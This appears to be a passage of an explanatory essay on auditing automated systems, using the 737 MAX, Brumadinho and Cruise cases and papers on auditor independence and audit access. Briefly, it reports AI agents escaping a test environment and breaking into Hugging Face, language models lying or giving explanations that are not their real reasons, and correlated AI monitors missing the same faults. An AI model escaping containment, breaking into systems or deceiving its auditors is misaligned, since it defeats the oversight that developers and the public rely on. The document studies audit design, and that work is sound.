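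German law requires cars that can hand control between a driver and a computer to record when control changes, when the car asks the driver to take over and when it has a technical fault. After an accident, the keeper must arrange for these data to be given to others who need them to make or defend a legal claim. The data must normally be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was involved in an accident. They are too limited to explain a wrong label, but the law shows that a legislature can give victims a narrow right of access without opening all records to everyone.

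A company could also prove that a record exists before anyone decides who may read it. At the time of the crash, the car would calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and send it to a public authority. The code would not reveal the file's contents, but the authority could use it to challenge a company that later denied having the file or produced an edited version. Tesla's automatic confirmation worked a little like this by proving that the snapshot had arrived, but the only copy of that confirmation outside the company was in the wrecked car.

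### When a complete log does not explain the decision

Even an injured person with every file may not find out why a neural network acted as it did. Suppose the last step in the robot's detector adds up 500 numbers from the layer before and gets −0.8. A standard formula turns this sum into the score:

1 ÷ (1 + e^0.8) = 0.31

If the sum had been zero, the score would have been 0.5 and the arm would have slowed. A log could store all 500 numbers and the millions of calculations behind them. But probably no single number stands for "kneeling" or "partly hidden by the conveyor", so an engineer could reproduce the score exactly and still not understand it. Sometimes the engineer can't even reproduce it, because chips differ in how they round numbers, and a score of 0.499 in the factory might become 0.501 in the laboratory.

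Engineers learn more by changing the picture or the training data and running the network again. They could edit the conveyor out of Tuesday's picture and see whether the score rises. The supplier could also retrain the network with 2,000 more pictures of kneeling people. If the new version scored the same frame at 0.9, the lack of such pictures was probably the cause. The best reason to keep the original frame and the exact network is that these experiments need both.

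For most questions of responsibility, this is enough. A court does not have to understand all 500 numbers to decide that a supplier should have tested its detector on people who kneel. The British government seems to take a similar view of cars. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, it saw no need to make explainability a separate principle in its draft safety standard. That is defensible if companies must keep records good enough for such experiments, but the data rules that would require this do not exist yet.

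The design of the car also limits what a log can show. The taxi has separate programs for labelling, forecasting and planning, so an investigator can see that the error began with the label. Some newer systems use a single network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking. Such a car might hit the same man without producing the label "sign" or anything comparable to log. Its developers could train it to describe its reasons in words, but research on language models has found that the reasons a model gives are not always the ones that determined its answer. An investigator would have to test the description by having people carry boxes across the road and checking whether the car brakes.

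## Whether delegated checkers find and report the faults that matter

An outside checker can test whether a car brakes for people carrying boxes, before an accident as well as after one. The checker needs access to the car, the skill to think of this test, and the freedom to refuse approval if the car fails to brake. The public cannot watch the test, so it has to trust that the checker has all three.

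That trust proved misplaced with the Boeing 737 MAX, a dam at Brumadinho in Brazil, and Cruise's driverless taxis. The aircraft's software followed fixed rules and the dam was a wall of mining waste, so neither involved machine learning. Both cases are still relevant to delegated checking because ordinary engineering could have exposed the faults. The checks failed because of who did them, what the checkers knew and who paid them, and a neural network would only have made the checking harder.

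### The Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation authorities have let private individuals help inspect and test aircraft since the 1920s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021). Rules adopted in 2005 allow the FAA to authorise a whole company to have its own employees do certification work on the agency's behalf. The FAA argues that this frees its engineers to focus on new and safety-critical features.

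MCAS was both. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in rare conditions. Boeing added MCAS to push the nose down automatically, and connected it to only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle of the oncoming air. In March 2016 Boeing changed the design of MCAS. That September the FAA delegated certification of the flight control computer, including MCAS, to Boeing. By then Boeing's engineers were doing 87 per cent of the certification work on the aircraft, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

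*Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) reports the inspector general's finding that Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant, so the FAA did not focus on it. If the agency had known how much the system mattered, it could have kept the review of MCAS for its own engineers. The FAA received a full account of how MCAS worked only in January 2019. By then, Lion Air flight 610 had crashed after a false sensor reading led MCAS to push the plane's nose down more than 20 times. In March 2019, a similar failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302.

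Boeing surveyed its delegated engineers in 2016, after the FAA had found evidence of interference. Almost 40 per cent of those who answered said they had experienced undue pressure. Yet seven internal audits in 2018 and 2019 found no breach of the FAA's rules on such pressure and concluded that Boeing had explained its reporting procedures well, though one noted that staff doubted these procedures would protect them.

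Delegation does not explain everything that went wrong, because the FAA itself found the danger after the first crash and misjudged how long it could wait. Its analysts estimated that the MAX would cause 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times the agency's limit. They expected about 15 crashes over the life of the fleet unless Boeing changed the software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it believed new instructions to pilots would control the risk until July 2019, but the second crash came in March.

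Investigators drew different conclusions about delegation. A special committee appointed by the transportation secretary called it an appropriate and effective tool, and wanted to keep it but make the delegated staff completely independent. The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" and an FAA that was too close to Boeing. Boeing and the FAA pointed out that the aircraft had complied with the rules. The House staff replied that the rules needed repair if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in five months.

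Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020:

- The FAA must approve or reject each person a company nominates for delegated work.
- Nobody may put undue pressure on these people or give them conflicting duties.
- Manufacturers must disclose how automated flight controls work and how they can fail. Each violation can cost up to $1 million.
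- The FAA may not delegate certain safety assessments until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react.

The duty to disclose addresses the MCAS failure most directly, because the agency cannot decide what to check itself unless it knows what is new. The protection for staff has been only partly effective. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation against delegated staff, but that managers could still affect their pay and lay-off ranking. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General lists two of its 14 recommendations as still open, including one to update the rule for approving new versions of existing aircraft.

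Having the FAA do the work itself would not have guaranteed independence either. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

### The dam at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019 a dam holding back waste from an iron-ore mine near Brumadinho collapsed and killed 270 people. The mining company, Vale, had to obtain regular declarations that its dams were stable, and it could choose and pay the firm that made them. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had declared this dam stable in June and September 2018.

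A dam's factor of safety is its strength divided by the load on it, and a dam with a factor below 1 is expected to collapse. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated a factor of 1.09 for the way this dam eventually failed, with wet waste suddenly losing its strength. Vale's own advisers had recommended at least 1.3. The margin above 1 allows for errors in the estimates. If the waste were 10 per cent weaker than estimated, a factor of 1.3 would fall to 1.17, but this dam's factor would fall to 0.98.

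The checkers therefore had the access and skill to find the problem. In May 2018 one of them wrote to colleagues that the dam seemed likely to fail the test, and that they could not properly sign if it did. He expected Vale to press them to sign anyway. Brazilian prosecutors said that Vale had replaced another firm, Tractebel, after it declined to certify the dam. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility for the collapse and maintains that its declarations complied with the rules.

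An assessor's right to refuse gives little protection if the company can hire someone more willing and the authority never hears about the refusal. The European Union requires notified bodies to report refusals. That rule would have helped here, but only if someone at the authority had read the report and stopped work at the mine.

Brazil then banned dams of this type, in which builders raise the wall in stages on top of the waste already behind it. Prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide in January 2020, including five from TÜV SÜD. In 2021 Vale agreed to pay about $7 billion in a settlement with the state of Minas Gerais and other authorities. A new international standard for the mining industry requires regular independent reviews of dams and bars the same contractor from carrying out two in a row. Reviewers therefore have less to gain from pleasing a client, but the client still chooses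 and pays them.

### What Cruise told the regulators

The officials who oversaw Cruise in San Francisco relied on the company for facts, though they did not work for it or depend on its fees for their jobs. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and moved the taxi towards the kerb, dragging her about six metres and causing severe injuries.

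Regulators had in effect delegated the first account of a crash to the company involved. Cruise had the car's video and data, and officials had no copy. The day after the crash, Cruise employees met officials and played a video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it saw only the first collision and stop, and learned about the dragging later from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that employees had tried to play the whole video but had internet problems, and that they had never mentioned the dragging aloud. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, also left it out.

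The penalties came from several bodies:

| Date | Body | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California's Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and extra reporting duties |
| November 2024 | US Department of Justice | $500,000 fine for a false report, under an agreement that deferred prosecution |

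The fines came to about $2.1 million, which a company owned by General Motors could easily pay. The suspension hurt the company much more. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors ended its funding for the taxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition.

The officials could have found the missing fact without knowing anything about neural networks, by asking for the original video file or asking how far the car had moved after it hit her. A regulator could require companies to provide both after every injury. Under such a rule, Cruise would have had to hand over the evidence or tell a direct lie. The extra reporting duties in NHTSA's settlement applied only to Cruise.

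### Aviation's long safety record

Flying became very safe under delegation, and critics of the practice have to explain why. In the 20 years before 2018, deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights fell by 95 per cent, according to FAA figures cited by the Senate Commerce Committee. Worldwide, there were 12.2 deaths per billion passengers in 2017, or about 50 deaths among 4.1 billion passengers. The MAX crashes killed about seven times that many people. AINonline's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that the inspector general praised the FAA's record over several decades while criticising its oversight of Boeing.

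This record is strong evidence that an industry can delegate much of its checking and still become very safe, but weaker evidence that delegation helped. Engines, pilot training and accident investigation all improved during the same years, and there was no comparison group of similar American airliners whose makers had no delegated powers.

The record also comes largely from checks that engineers understood well. A Boeing employee who tests a seat bolt against an established standard has a clear pass mark, and a second engineer can repeat the test. With MCAS, somebody first had to notice that a new function could endanger the aircraft. The robot's detector is closer to MCAS than to the bolt, because the main difficulty is thinking to test for the kneeling worker. Aviation also has a system for finding what a checker missed. Airlines and repair stations must report serious defects, and the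 FAA looks for patterns and can order repairs. A factory with a single robot has no comparable system unless someone collects reports from other factories.

### Grading a checker's independence

Boeing's delegated engineers and TÜV SÜD's inspectors were both supposed to be independent, yet neither could refuse approval without risk to a job or a contract. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that auditors should state how independent they are. Their protocol is for audits of AI agents, and for agents that carry out audits themselves. It grades independence from 0 to 3 in three respects:

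| Grade | Party: who controls the auditor? | Substrate: what technology do the two systems share? | Evidence: who could alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, tools and hosting | It is the agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, but some shared tools or hosting | The provider controls the logs |
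| 2 | A separate organisation that the company pays | A different model family, supplier and tools | Outsiders would notice later changes to signed records |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No shared learned component, or fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Protected hardware also prevents false records at the start |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. If a regulator's own inspector used the company's model to check the company's account, the audit would get 0 despite the inspector's authority. Boeing's engineers would get 1 for party, and TÜV SÜD would get 2. The officials who watched Cruise's video would get 3 for party but at most 1 for evidence.

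The grade for substrate addresses a problem that human inspectors rarely had to consider. A company might use one AI system to check another, and if both depend on the same underlying model, they may make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a formula from reliability engineering, where a single cause, such as a flood, can disable two pumps at once:

Chance that both miss a fault = γ + (1 − γ) × q²

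Here γ is the chance that both miss the fault for a shared reason, and q is the chance that either one misses it for a reason of its own when no shared reason applies.

Suppose the supplier of the robot's detector used an AI tool to look for dangerous faults, and an auditor repeated the search with a tool from the same model family. Each tool misses 10 per cent of faults, and nine-tenths of those misses have a shared cause, which is the paper's assumption for this kind of auditor. That makes γ 0.09. The remaining misses make q about 0.011, because 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.011 is 0.10. The chance that both tools miss a fault is then:

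0.09 + 0.91 × 0.011² = 0.0901

Out of 1,000 faults, the supplier's tool misses 100. The auditor's tool misses about 90 of the same faults and catches only about 10, while a fully independent tool with the same error rate would catch 90. If the audit is internal and the team reports only 60 per cent of what its tool finds, about 6 of those 100 faults reach anyone who can act on them (Ghanem and Al-Bander give 5.9 per cent).

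More tools of the same kind would hardly help, because they would all miss the 90 faults with a shared cause. Earlier research cited in the paper found that nine language-model judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

The model also compares ways to spend an audit budget. An outside firm that uses the company's own model family finds and reports 8.9 per cent of the faults in its worst category, even with records that nobody can secretly alter. An internal team with different technology and well-protected records finds and reports 51.6 per cent. A regulator's auditor who has to rely on the provider's logs finds and reports none in the worst category, because an operator could remove all evidence of the faults from the log.

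The paper makes clear that these figures follow from assumed values. When Ghanem and Al-Bander varied the assumptions within a range they considered reasonable, the 5.9 per cent figure ranged from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent. The model also counts only missed faults, so an auditor could score perfectly by objecting to everything.

A human checker can miss the same things as a neural network, even though they share no software. In a 1980s experiment, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. Checkers can miss the same things because some cases are hard, or because they start from the same mistaken belief, as Boeing and the FAA did about how quickly pilots would recognise and correct an MCAS failure. A public assessor who has only seen upright test dummies is as likely as the supplier to overlook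 kneeling workers.

### How much access an audit needs

Auditors usually ask for more access, and companies usually resist. In 2026 OpenAI's software agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes this case and then measures what different kinds of access add.

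They trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks, and varied how much of the audited model's internal activity the auditor could see, how many queries or examples it had, and how large it was.

In the first task, the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. More queries and a larger auditing network helped most, while access to the model's internals added little. This makes sense because the answer depends on the model's average outputs.

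In the second, the auditor had to catch a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. An auditor that saw only the final yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, scoring 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Access to the model's raw score raised this by 0.08 on average, and access to its internal layers added about 0.11 more.

In the third, the auditor looked for lies by four large language models. On the type of lie it had trained on, it scored 0.90 with 3,000 examples but no view of the models' internal layers, 0.92 with only 100 examples and one internal layer, and 0.98 with both the larger set of examples and internal access. On new types, even an auditor with full access and the most data averaged only 0.67, and more data sometimes lowered its score.

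The results suggest that an assessor of the robot's detector should ask for access that suits her question. To measure how often the detector misses kneeling people, she mainly needs many pictures of kneeling people and permission to run the detector on them. To check that the supplier is showing her the real scores, she may need to see inside the network or run it herself. The poor results on new types of lie also suggest that a safety-testing tool that finds known faults may miss new ones. However, Goyal and colleagues did not test a safety system, and the models in their first two tasks were very small.

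### Public and private checkers

Someone has to decide whether a public body or a private firm gets this access. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine auditing systems, most of them American. These systems cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial products and large online platforms, as well as cybersecurity at nuclear plants, electricity networks and government contractors.

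Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the possible harm was severe and uncertain, the information was sensitive, and a few large companies dominated the market. Private auditors did more where many products needed routine tests, as with radio devices. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that governments take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of advanced AI and leave more standardised audits to private firms under public supervision. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this.

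The comparison describes how the nine systems divide the work but does not measure which catch more faults. It places aviation among the systems with high public involvement, although Boeing's staff did most of the certification work on the MAX. The FAA's certification service employed about 1,350 people in 2021, but the office that mainly oversaw Boeing had about 40. A public body's signature on a certificate is therefore weak evidence of who examined the design.

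An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence about the effect of payment. Factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. In a study published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned some factories to a system in which a central fund paid the auditors, the researchers chose the auditors by lot, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the true figure was 59 per cent. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories cut their pollution.

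These results cast doubt on Ghanem and Al-Bander's assumption that an outside firm paid by the company reports 90 per cent of what it finds. In their model, such a firm, with different technology and well-protected records, finds and reports 77.3 per cent of faults in its worst category. If it reported only 7 in every 59 faults it found, as the Gujarat figures suggest, this would fall to about 10 per cent. Pollution auditing in Gujarat was unusually lax, so the true figure for car or machine assessors is probably much higher. But the calculation shows that who pays the firm could affect reporting far more than the model suggests.

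In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors of leading AI developers disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits. A separate body would check the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The paper also calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. The Gujarat system is an existing alternative that could be used for cars and machinery. Manufacturers could pay a fixed fee into a fund, and the authority could assign a qualified assessor by lot.

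### What data would settle the question

No authority has published figures showing how well delegated checking works for AI in cars or machinery. The most direct way to get them would be for an authority to prepare safety files for imaginary systems that detect people near robots, and to hide a serious fault in each file, such as test pictures with no kneeling people. Some assessors would review the files believing that the manufacturer had chosen and was paying them, and others believing that the authority had assigned them by lot.

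Such a study need not be large. If assessors chosen by lot found and reported 80 per cent of the faults, and those chosen by manufacturers 60 per cent, about 80 files in each group would usually be enough to distinguish the difference from chance. If the two groups did equally well, the objection to payment by manufacturers would be much weaker. If both missed most of the faults, changing who pays would not be enough, and the authority would need to improve training or access.

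Authorities could also recheck a random sample of real approvals. Suppose a company's delegated engineers approve 2,000 items a year, and the authority rechecks 100 of them and finds three serious mistakes. The best estimate for the year is 60 serious mistakes, although the true number could plausibly be from about 12 to 170. The sample has to be random because a regulator normally keeps the hardest decisions for itself, so simply comparing its mistakes with the company's would make delegation look better than it is.

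Records of refusals would also be useful evidence. An assessor who has approved 500 machines and refused none may have excellent clients or low standards. The authority could look more closely if manufacturers often moved to that assessor after another had refused them. Prosecutors said Vale changed assessors after a refusal.

Planted faults can test only for dangers somebody has already imagined. To learn about the others, investigators could record after each serious accident whether the checker had seen evidence of the fault beforehand. At Brumadinho, TÜV SÜD's engineers had calculated the safety factor of 1.09 themselves, so more access would not have helped them. With the 737 MAX, the FAA did not have a full account of MCAS, so its engineers could not have refused to approve a danger they did not know about. Authorities should first change how they appoint and protect assessors if most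 accidents resembled Brumadinho, or first make companies disclose more if most resembled the MAX.
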